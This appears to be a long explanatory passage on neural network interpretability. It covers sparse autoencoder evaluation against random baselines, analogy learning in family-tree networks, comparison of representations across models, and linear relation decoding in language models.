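The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activities, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training favours sparsity. The standard version also fixes the length of the columns of W_dec (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). Otherwise, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents' activities and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions enforce sparsity directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k most active latents and sets the others to zero.

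If this works, each latent stands for one feature, and researchers can again read a code one unit at a time. But the objective rewards sparse reconstruction, which isn't the same as finding the model's features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent active at a time. It could do this by giving each activation vector its own latent, but researchers would then learn nothing about the features the vectors share.

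A milder problem is feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for "English" and another for "Colin". Colin is always English, so activating both latents for him is redundant. The autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by building "English" into the Colin latent and leaving the English latent off for him. The English latent then means "English, except Colin", and a researcher could easily mistake that exception for a fact about the language model.

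### Testing autoencoders on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores for autoencoders depend on the language model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before training, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so the input no longer showed which token it was.

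To score each latent, a language model described it from texts that activate it, and a language model then used the description to judge whether other texts had the right tokens highlighted. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves information about its input. The word "trainers" starts from the same vector each time, and random layers keep the resulting vectors similar across texts. An untrained family-tree network likewise keeps its vectors for questions about aunts similar. One latent from an untrained Pythia model responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, medical simulators and sports shoes. Its automatic description included people who train others, but also units of measurement and abbreviations.

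Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models. It was usually lower in random models and didn't show the same growth, so most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The trained model also had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

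Critics mostly accepted the result but thought it showed a weakness in the scoring. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe. The commenter quoted a similar control from Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. The researchers had found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but they couldn't make much sense of the other features.

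Karvonen and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using more measures. Autoencoders did much better on the trained model in most tests, including sparse probing, which checks whether one latent or a few can predict a labelled concept such as a person's profession. Scores for automatic descriptions were only slightly higher on the trained model. These results support both the claim that autoencoders pick up structure that comes from training and the claim that description scores are a poor way to detect it. Ordinary probes on the model's raw activity also need an untrained baseline, since they were 94 percent accurate on the trained model and 84 percent accurate on the untrained one.

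### Testing autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong directions. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types tested explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

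For their second test, they kept a trained language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the autoencoder random. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays random, and the autoencoder learns only when to use it.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the autoencoder learns only thresholds and directions.
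- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The table gives their results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 latents active at a time. Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing the latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people there speak.

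| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Across all the models and settings that Korznikov and colleagues tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Their conclusion that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong.

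The differences in the probing result are still strikingly small. Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B by probing the model's own units, without an autoencoder. Full training improves on that by only 0.07, and random directions achieve more than half of that improvement. Random directions do this well partly because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some will match a concept by chance.

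The editing result is less convincing because only the soft-frozen version matches full training, and that version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

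### What remains in dispute

Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues agree that good reconstruction and easily described latents don't prove that an autoencoder has found a model's features, and both recommend random baselines as a routine check. Neither group concludes that sparse autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods.

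Researchers mainly disagree about how much of the problem lies in the scores and how much in the autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that better measures can reveal real differences between autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstruct activity slightly less well than some rivals but are much better at keeping separate concepts apart. That suggests researchers can improve autoencoders if they stop judging them mainly by reconstruction. But in the tests on artificial data, some popular designs missed nearly all the features even when the data fit the superposition hypothesis perfectly, and better scoring alone won't fix that.

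It is also unclear whether one latent should correspond to one feature, since a group of latents might represent a feature together. Korznikov and colleagues object that this would undermine the usual reason for training an autoencoder, which is to label and edit latents individually. They also tested probes that used five latents at once, and full training beat the best restricted version by only 3 to 8 percent.

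## Do networks find the structure that two families share, and do different networks find the same one?

A network could store the shape of a family once and use it for both trees. Each matching pair, such as Colin and Alfonso, would then have the same code apart from nationality. Hinton had two pieces of evidence that his network did this. Most of its person units had similar weights for each English person and the Italian in the same position. On test questions, the outputs also leaned slightly towards the matching person in the other family.

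Hinton's design made the match easier to find because both families used the same 12 relation inputs, so whatever the network learned about "father" from the English questions carried over to the Italian ones. For this reason Douglas Blank, in *Learning to See Analogies*, classed Hinton's result as an analogy within a single domain, and he tried a harder version without relation names. His network received a pair of people from one family, such as Victoria and Penelope, with Victoria marked, and had to mark the corresponding person in a pair from the other family. When Blank left out all the examples that paired an English family member with an Italian one, the network couldn't match the two families.

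He then used six families of six people and trained the network on matches between them, leaving out only the matches between one pair of families. On 104 test matches between those two, the network was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for guessing. But it had been trained on many examples of matches between the other pairs, and a stricter test would give it no hint that the families match.

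### An analogy between two alphabets

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) tested this in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*. They started with a small version of the family-tree task, in which a network receives a letter and turns on the letters that can come before it. In the English half, R can follow P or D, as in "draw", and L can follow P or S. In the Greek half, ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ. The two halves have the same structure but share no input or output units.

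A linear network can't keep this analogy because it has no squashing function. If its hidden activity changed in the same way from R to L as from ρ to λ, each output would also change by the same amount in both cases. But the D output has to fall from 1 to 0 between R and L and stay at 0 between ρ and λ, so the network needs a separate code for each alphabet's distinction.

Lampinen and colleagues then added a single nonlinearity, a ReLU at the output. In the most common solution, the totals before that step were approximately these, with one column for each input letter:

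| Output | R | L | ρ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| δ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| σ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU turns each −1 into 0, which gives the correct answers. The D total now also falls by 1 between ρ and λ, but it falls from 0 to −1, so the output doesn't change.

Two hidden units are enough for this. The first can be +1 for Latin letters and −1 for Greek ones, and the second can be +1 for R and ρ and −1 for L and λ. If D adds half of each, its total is 1 for R, 0 for L and ρ, and −1 for λ. The second unit represents the analogy because it has the same value for R and ρ. A linear network needs three hidden units for the same task.

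The networks in the main experiment had four hidden units, enough to learn the alphabets separately, but about 75 percent of the runs found the shared structure. Lampinen and colleagues traced this to the order in which a network learns. It first learns how often each output is on, and then which outputs belong to which alphabet. At that point, R produces 1 for P and 0.5 for both D and S. A hidden unit may happen to be slightly more active for R and ρ than for L and λ. For R, the D output is too low and the S output too high, so backpropagation raises the unit's weight to D and lowers its weight to S. For ρ, it raises the weight to δ and lowers the weight to σ, so the same unit now separates D from S and δ from σ.

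This causes some leakage between the alphabets, but at first the leakage adds very little error. If D and S move from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the squared error for R falls from 0.5 to 0.32, while stray activity of 0.1 in δ and −0.1 in σ adds back only 0.02. Linear networks go through the same stage, but they must later remove the leakage to reach zero error. Networks with a ReLU don't have to, as long as the totals for the wrong alphabet end up at or below zero.

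### Two ways to match two families

Lampinen and colleagues next returned to Hinton's trees and gave each family its own relation inputs, as if one family said "uncle" and the other "zio". The families then had only the pattern of their relationships in common. Lampinen and colleagues also replaced Hinton's three hidden layers with a single layer of 12 units.

To look for the analogy, they applied singular value decomposition to the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer. This splits the weight matrix into components that each pair a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the hidden units. For each component, they multiplied the value for every English input by the value for the matching Italian input and added the products. The sum is large when matching inputs have large values of the same sign. They then shuffled the inputs 1,000 times and recalculated the sum each time. A component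 passed if its real sum was higher than 95 percent of the shuffled sums.

Across 100 random initializations, a median of four of the 12 components passed, and every network had at least one that did. By chance, 5 percent of components would pass, an average of 0.6 per network, and 54 percent of networks would have none.

The family trees also match in a second way, if one tree is flipped from left to right and the sexes are swapped, so that fathers become mothers and uncles become aunts. "Colin's father is James" then corresponds to "Sophia's mother is Lucia" instead of "Alfonso's father is Marco", and every other fact has a counterpart too. Hinton's shared relation inputs favoured the ordinary match, since English and Italian questions about fathers used the same unit. With separate relation inputs, the training data do not favour either match.

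When Lampinen and colleagues counted components that fitted either match, the median rose from four to six, and every network had at least three. They estimated that 3 percent of networks would reach three by chance. That looks too low, because each component can now pass either of two tests. If the tests are independent, the figure is about 10 percent. Even then, it is extremely unlikely that all 100 networks would reach three by chance.

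A researcher who expected the ordinary match and didn't test the mirror image would miss part of what these networks share between the families, and might conclude that the remaining components were specific to one family. A single network can also mix the two matches. A component for generation fits both, because Colin, Charlotte, Alfonso and Sophia are all in the youngest generation. A component for sex can fit only the ordinary match, because the mirror image swaps the sexes. So a weak score on the ordinary match could mean that a network found no shared structure, or that it found a different match.

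Similar input weights don't show that the shared structure affects the network's answers. Thibodeau, Flusberg and colleagues (2011), in *On the Emergence of Analogical Inference*, tested whether it does with two invented families, the Stripes and the Solids. In one version, the Stripes' son owns and walks the family dog. The Solids' daughter owns theirs, but the training data leave out who walks it. The network's strongest answer for who walks the Solids' dog was the daughter, even when the two families had no output units in common. Early in training, it had favoured the Stripes' son.

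In an earlier version, the daughter owned the dog in both families. The network also answered correctly there after training on both families, but when Thibodeau and colleagues trained it only on the Solids, it answered that the dog walked itself, so training on the second family had made a difference. In the version where the Stripes' son owned the dog, the useful match was also between the two dog owners, a son and a daughter, and comparing sons with sons would have missed it.

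### Comparing networks by their distances

Different networks may also find the same structure. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a network captures what concepts mean by where it places them in its activation space, with similar concepts close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two networks can have different numbers of units and different weights. We can't say that "Colin" has the same position in both unless we already know which dimensions mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning was what Churchland had set out to explain.

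Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances instead of positions. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the hidden activity for each.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activity patterns. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

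The comparison works for networks with different numbers of units and doesn't require knowing what any unit represents. As with clustering, rotating a code doesn't affect the result, and neither does changing its overall scale.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In one experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 3 to 10. The average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93, although the hidden codes correlated only about 0.2 with the inputs. Part of this agreement came from the task, because training networks to produce the same five labels tends to put samples of one colour close together in any hidden layer and different colours far apart.

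The evidence was weaker for networks that received their inputs in different forms. The first experiment used four input encodings. Networks trained on three of them had correlations above 0.8, but those three encodings were already similar. The fourth numbered the samples in order. In the second experiment, networks that used a numbering scheme had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used the light measurements. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause of the low correlation.

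Replying to Churchland in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) doubted that similarity could replace identity, because things are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble one without a tiger. Likewise, two family-tree networks could have very similar distances overall but differ in whether they separate Margaret from Victoria, which decides whether a network names Colin's mother as his aunt. The distance measure thus answers the objection that two networks can't be compared at all, but networks with a high score may still disagree on the distinctions that matter for a particular question.

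### When two networks have to agree

A low score can also be misleading. The earlier four-person code has one unit for generation and one for branch. Tripling the generation unit's activity preserves both features, and the next layer can get the same answers by dividing its weight on that unit by three. But Christopher's distance from Victoria grows from 2 to 6 while his distance from Andrew stays at 2, so the correlation with the original code drops from 1 to 0.56.

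Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out when this freedom disappears. A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁),

so Q can rotate or stretch the hidden code without changing any answer. Stretching usually requires larger weights, though. Suppose the generation unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so the squared weights add up to 2. After the stretch, the weights are 3 and 1/3, and their squares add up to about 9.1. A rotation leaves the sum unchanged.

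Saxe and colleagues proved that if two linear networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, both have the same similarities among their hidden patterns, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. In their simulations, networks that started from small random weights developed nearly the same similarities, while networks that started from large weights learned the same answers but developed different ones.

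This could explain Sejnowski and Rosenberg's result, in which three versions of NETtalk had different weights but nearly the same clustering tree. It also means that agreement between networks depends on how they are trained as well as on the task. Weight decay, for example, probably pushes networks towards agreement. The proof covers only linear networks, so for nonlinear networks this is a reasonable expectation rather than a proven result.

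### The Kennedys in small networks and language models

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) returned to family trees to test whether small networks and language models represent the same structure. They used three real families: the Kennedys, the Nehru-Gandhis and the Rothschilds. Their small network learned a vector for each person. The rest of the network, called the decoder, took two people's vectors and estimated the probability that each relation held between them.

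When the only relation was descent, many networks arranged people on a plane so that each person's descendants fell inside a cone starting at that person's point. The cone had the same shape and direction for everyone. After a suitable change of axes, the rule is that person j descends from person i if j is lower on both coordinates. Baek and colleagues wrote this as

p = σ(E_i1 − E_j1) σ(E_i0 − E_j0),

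where E_i0 and E_i1 are person i's coordinates and σ is a logistic function with adjustable steepness.

For example, a code for Hinton's English family could place Christopher at (4, 6), Andrew at (6, 4), Victoria at (3, 5), James at (5, 3) and Colin at (2, 2). A person descends from anyone who is higher on both coordinates. Victoria is lower than Christopher on both but higher than Andrew on the second, so she descends only from Christopher. Colin is lower than the other four on both, so he descends from all of them. If Colin is below Victoria and Victoria is below Christopher, Colin must be below Christopher, so the code can get Colin's descent from Christopher right without training on it.

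Baek and colleagues trained 200 networks on each tree, then checked how many of the successful ones worked with the cone rule after a nearly linear transformation of their vectors.

| Family | Learned all training facts | Also at least 99 percent accurate with the cone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 |

The cone is clearly a common solution, but "universal" is too strong. Fewer than half of the successful Kennedy networks passed.

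With 18 relations instead of one, the networks usually developed features for generation and sex. Hinton's person units had no feature for sex, but this decoder needs one to determine whether a particular person is someone's aunt or uncle, because that person's vector is its only source of information about their sex.

For the language models, Baek and colleagues prompted each model to recall the Kennedy family tree and then asked whether one named person was related to another in a particular way. They recorded the activation vector at the end of the first person's name, kept only the part of the tree that the model recalled well, and reduced the vectors to their ten main directions of variation. They then used a nearly linear map to convert the results into input for a small network's decoder, and used the decoder's accuracy as the score. The decoder was more accurate with vectors from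 Llama-3.1-70B than with random vectors.

The random comparison is essential because even a linear map with an added constant can usually send 11 points in ten dimensions to any targets, so a good fit on a small tree proves little by itself. Names are another problem, because a name such as "John" suggests a person's sex before the model uses any family relationship. Hinton's one-hot inputs removed this clue. Baek and colleagues found that sex was often the direction along which the language models' vectors varied most, with some information about generation in later directions. Generation is more convincing evidence than sex, although a model could also have learned generation from dates and other facts about the Kennedys.

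Baek and colleagues also joined language models directly by training a single linear layer to connect the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, a method called stitching. The stitched models could still produce fluent text, with somewhat higher prediction error. The original models had 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and some pairs came from different developers. One stitched model wrote a grammatical sentence about functional MRI but said that it produces images of the heart. Middle layers connected reasonably well, while the layer that first turns tokens into vectors hardly connected to any layer.

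A stretched generation unit affects the distance measure but not stitching, because the linear connecting layer can undo the stretch. But that layer learns from data, so its success shows only that the second model can use the information after a linear conversion, and the two models could still arrange it quite differently. Stitching in layers from an untrained model would show how much the connecting layer can achieve without learned structure.

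To explain the agreement, Baek and colleagues proposed that networks find general solutions when resources are scarce. In their experiments, a decoder that was too small couldn't fit the tree, and one that was too large memorized it and did worse on new facts. Lampinen's letter task fits this idea, since networks with two hidden units had to use the analogy, while about a quarter of the runs with four hidden units didn't use it.

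The latest version of the study, retitled *Investigating Representation Universality*, draws a more cautious conclusion. It says the results "might support" universality, and that the question is hard to study because nobody knows the true form in which a language model represents a graph. It also adds an experiment that gives five models the family tree in the prompt. The researchers trained a probe to find a cone-shaped arrangement, then changed the models' activity to test whether the arrangement affects their answers. Supplying the tree in the prompt avoids relying on what a model learned about the Kennedys in training. But it may allow simpler solutions, since *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that a model can solve a related graph task by copying what followed the same word earlier in the prompt.

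### Are larger models converging?

In 2024, researchers at MIT put forward a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, distinguish this from the stronger idea that different models contain matching individual units. The Platonic hypothesis requires only that the similarities between items match across networks, which is what Laakso and Cottrell measured.

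Some of the best recent evidence that different networks find the same structure comes from language models. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, used linear maps to transfer individual features between models, and some classes of feature kept their function. The method also made training sparse autoencoders more efficient, which would be surprising if small and large models had nothing in common. Transferring individual features is more informative than computing a single similarity score because it shows which features carry over. The agreement between models was uneven, since features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from those related to the structure of text.

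Research on image models suggests that different networks don't always find the same structure. *Nature vs. Nurture* describes an attempt to translate between every pair in a varied set of image models by passing their codes through one shared space. The translations had clear limits, which the researchers linked to differences in the models' architecture and training. Saxe's small-scale simulations with large starting weights also showed that networks can learn the same task without learning the same code. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team at the Swiss university re-examined the Platonic hypothesis and found a more complex picture than general convergence.

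Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about how systems work when they compare them by which inputs each one responds to similarly. They suggest that this could explain contradictory findings about whether image networks resemble the primate visual system. Two systems might group the same pictures together while relying on different properties of them, if those properties usually occur together. In Hinton's trees, for instance, this kind of comparison could not distinguish a network that codes "English" from one that codes "related to Christopher", because both labels fit the same people.

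Selective reporting may also make models look more alike than they are. The LessWrong essay *An ontology of representations limits of universality* points out that researchers notice features that recur across models, such as edge detectors in image networks. They are less likely to report a unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, a combination that may occur in only one model. A fair test would first choose features in one model, including ones nobody can name, and then count how many have a counterpart in the other.

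*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) criticizes the usual measures for giving one score to a whole set of inputs, which hides where models agree and where they don't. Hinton's 24 people have 276 distances between them, and only 23 of those involve Colin, so two networks could place him in completely different parts of the tree and still get a high score. Reporting the agreement separately for each person would reveal the disagreement about Colin.

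## Can a family relation be written as a simple map between vectors?

To get from Colin to his aunts, Hinton's 1986 network applies four sets of weights, each followed by a squashing function. Paccanaro and Hinton replaced these steps with a single multiplication in a method called linear relational embedding. Each person is a vector and each relation is a matrix, and multiplying the two should give a vector close to the one for the right answer. If each vector has three numbers, the 24 people and 12 relations take 24 × 3 + 12 × 9 = 180 numbers, compared with 576 weights in the 1986 network.

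### Why plain squared error collapses

Training has to find the vectors and the matrices together. Minimizing the squared distance ‖Ra − b‖² over all the triples, where a is the first person's vector, R the relation's matrix and b the answer's vector, isn't enough, because shrinking the vectors reduces the error. If we halve every person's vector and leave the matrices alone, each difference Ra − b also halves, so the error falls to a quarter. The error keeps falling as the vectors shrink, and reaches zero when they are all zero. Margaret and Christopher then have the same vector, so nothing distinguishes them.

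Paccanaro and Hinton instead trained the system to pick the right person out of all the candidates. They treated Ra as a noisy observation of somebody's vector, which gives each answer the probability

P(b | a, R) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖Ra − v‖²),

where v runs over everyone in both families. Training maximizes the logarithm of this probability, summed over the triples. If all the vectors collapse to zero, each of the 24 people gets a probability of only 1/24, so training pushes people apart.

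A question with K right answers has K triples, each with a weight of 1/K. In one trained system, the result for Colin's aunts was at a distance of 1.61 from Jennifer, 1.65 from Margaret and at least 3.06 from everyone else. With those distances, the formula gives Jennifer 54 percent and Margaret 46 percent, and leaves about a tenth of a percent for the other 22 people.

In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reduced the influence of the denominator as training went on. They needed it early to prevent the collapse, but the goal is for Ra to equal b. For relations with several answers, they could not remove it entirely, because Ra can equal the vectors for both Margaret and Jennifer only if those vectors are the same.

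In a variant with six relations that didn't specify sex, including "spouse" and "sibling", two numbers per person were too few. Christopher and Penelope ended up with identical vectors, as did Colin and Charlotte, so the system treated each of them as the spouse or sibling of both the right person and themselves. It made 14 errors on 112 triples. With three numbers per person it made none, so "spouse" did separate the couples once the vectors were large enough. Paccanaro and Hinton didn't report whether the extra dimension encoded sex.

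### Adding three as a rotation

Arithmetic shows more clearly what a matrix can do. Suppose there are ten numbers, 0 to 9, and nine operations, −4 to +4, that wrap around, so that 9 + 3 = 2. One can solve this by hand with two-dimensional vectors. If the numbers are placed in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, with 0 at 0 degrees, then "+3" is the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. It moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7.

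Paccanaro and Hinton trained their system on 70 of the 90 possible triples, and it completed all 90 correctly. It also arranged the numbers in a circle, but in a different order. Its matrix for "+3" rotates by about 36 degrees and its matrix for "+1" by about −108 degrees, so the numbers run 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. This order works equally well because steps of three also visit all ten numbers before returning to 0. A researcher who expected to find neighbouring numbers side by side would have missed the structure.

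The missing triples are easy to infer because each operation's matrix has few free parameters. A two-by-two matrix has four entries and each triple puts two constraints on them, so two triples should be enough once the vectors for the numbers are set. The training set had about eight triples for each operation. In practice, on a similar problem without wrapping, the system needed four to six triples to learn a new operation but only one to position a new number.

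When Paccanaro and Hinton added multiplication and division to ordinary addition and subtraction, the two-dimensional system couldn't learn them all, and its multiplication matrices sent every number to zero. Using three dimensions solved the problem, but a two-dimensional solution also exists. If each number n is written as the vector (n, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) adds three, and the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) multiplies by three. The search had missed a linear map that existed, so when a linear map fails to fit a language model, one that fits may still exist.

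### Relations as offsets

A simpler idea is to represent a relation as a fixed vector added to the vector of the first item. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google made this idea famous in 2013 with word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear around it. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if one offset led from male words to female ones. In the same year, Antoine Bordes and colleagues built TransE, which represents database facts so that a + r should be close to b for a true triple (a, r, b).

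Offsets work well for numbers on a line, where "+3" moves everything by the same amount. They fail on families. Let m be the offset for "mother". Then

Colin + m = Victoria and Charlotte + m = Victoria,

so Colin = Charlotte. Any two siblings must have the same vector. A matrix M avoids this, because M × Colin = M × Charlotte requires only that M erase the difference between them.

A fixed offset also fails for "spouse". If s is the offset, then James + s = Victoria and Victoria + s = James. Adding the equations gives 2s = 0, so married couples would have the same vector. Order is also lost. Colin's mother's father is Christopher and his father's mother is Christine, but adding the offsets for "mother" and "father" to Colin's vector gives the same result in either order, so Christopher and Christine would have the same vector too. Offsets can't represent numbers that wrap around after ten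 either, because ten steps of "+1" must return to the start, which makes the offset zero.

These contradictions assume that the equations hold exactly. If the right answer only has to be the vector nearest to the result, a system can give Colin and Charlotte slightly different vectors. But it still has to place siblings close together, which makes it worse at questions that depend on telling them apart.

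### What the analogy tests measured

The king and queen example became the model for a standard test, in which a system completes thousands of such analogies. Critics soon found that the test made the offset method look better than it was. The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that, without this rule, the nearest word is often one of the three. The offset from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distances between most words, so adding it to "king" tends to give a point still nearest to "king". Once the rule excludes "king", the system may choose "queen" simply because it is close to "king". Linzen therefore recommended comparing the offset method with baselines that ignore part of the analogy, and some of these did surprisingly well.

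Results also depended on which relations were tested. Anna Gladkova and colleagues built a broader test with 40 relations, and word vectors did much worse on it than on the standard one. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that researchers could not explain why analogies worked for some relations but not others. A decade later, researchers faced the same question with matrices in place of offsets.

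### Scoring pairs with a bilinear form

Both schemes so far compute an answer and look for the nearest person. RESCAL, which Maximilian Nickel and colleagues introduced in 2011, scores a pair of people instead:

score(a, R, b) = aᵀRb.

This is a bilinear relation. For Colin and "aunt", the product aᵀR gives a list of weights, and each candidate's score is the weighted sum of the numbers in that person's vector. Margaret and Jennifer can both score highly even if their vectors differ in every way that doesn't affect this sum.

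Reversing a relation is easy, because aᵀRb = bᵀRᵀa. If R scores husbands, its transpose Rᵀ (R with rows and columns exchanged) scores wives. If the system uses the transpose, "Victoria's husband is James" and "James's wife is Victoria" therefore get the same score. Reversing a matrix map would require the inverse R⁻¹, which doesn't exist for a "mother" matrix that maps siblings to the same vector.

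Bilinear relations can also be chained by multiplication. Suppose each person has a one-hot vector, so that R is just a table of ones and zeros showing who is related to whom. The entry for Colin and James in R_mother R_husband is

Σ_c (1 if c is Colin's mother) × (1 if James is c's husband),

which is 1, because Victoria satisfies both conditions. The product is therefore the table for "father". With shorter vectors this is exact only if the people's vectors are spread evenly over the space, in the sense that Σ_c ccᵀ is the identity matrix. Researchers went looking for this form in 2025 in language models trained on 1,000 synthetic families.

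| If the rule held exactly | Offset | Matrix map | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a true triple | a + r = b | Ra = b | aᵀRb is high |
| Numbers per relation, for vectors of length n | n | n² | n² |
| Two siblings with one mother | siblings coincide | no problem | no problem |
| One nephew with two aunts | aunts coincide | aunts coincide | no problem |
| Reversed relation | −r | R⁻¹, if it exists | Rᵀ |
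| R₁ followed by R₂ | r₁ + r₂ | R₂R₁ | R₁R₂ |

### Taking the matrix out of a language model

Paccanaro and Hinton designed their system to represent each relation as a matrix. Language models aren't designed that way, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether they behave as if they were. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the", which the model continues with "trumpet". Let s be the activation vector at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the vector in the last layer that produces the next token. The many nonlinear layers between them together form a function o = F(s).

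Hernandez and colleagues didn't train a map from s to o. They calculated the Jacobian of F, a table that records how much each number in o changes when one nudges each number in s. Near a known subject s₀, with J the Jacobian at that point,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀),

which has the form Ws + b, a matrix plus a constant. (The offset scheme is the special case in which W changes nothing.) They averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation and applied the result to new subjects. The averaged matrix turned out to underestimate how strongly o changes, so they multiplied it by a constant. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a constant of 2.25 raised the average agreement with the model's own answers from 43 to 59 percent.

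"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, including facts, word forms and common stereotypes, and kept only the examples that the model answered correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. It scored between 84 and 87 percent for capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt, and about 93 percent for superlatives such as "biggest". An offset alone did worse than the full map.

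No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6 percent when matching companies to their chief executives, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The methods mostly did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggested that the range of such names may be too large for a single layer to encode linearly.

### Do the matrices belong to the relations?

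GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so giving each of 47 relations its own matrix takes about 788 million parameters. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building each relation's matrix by mixing a few shared ones. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) did something very similar in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. In the simpler of their two designs, a vector for each relation sets the proportions for mixing a small set of shared matrices. With fewer than a million parameters, the shared system outperformed low-rank matrices that they had trained separately for each relation.

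These maps differ somewhat from Hernandez's. Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers and scored them against those answers rather than the model's own, so they show what a linear map can extract from a subject's vector. On new subjects, the shared system did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations, and worse for the other 13.

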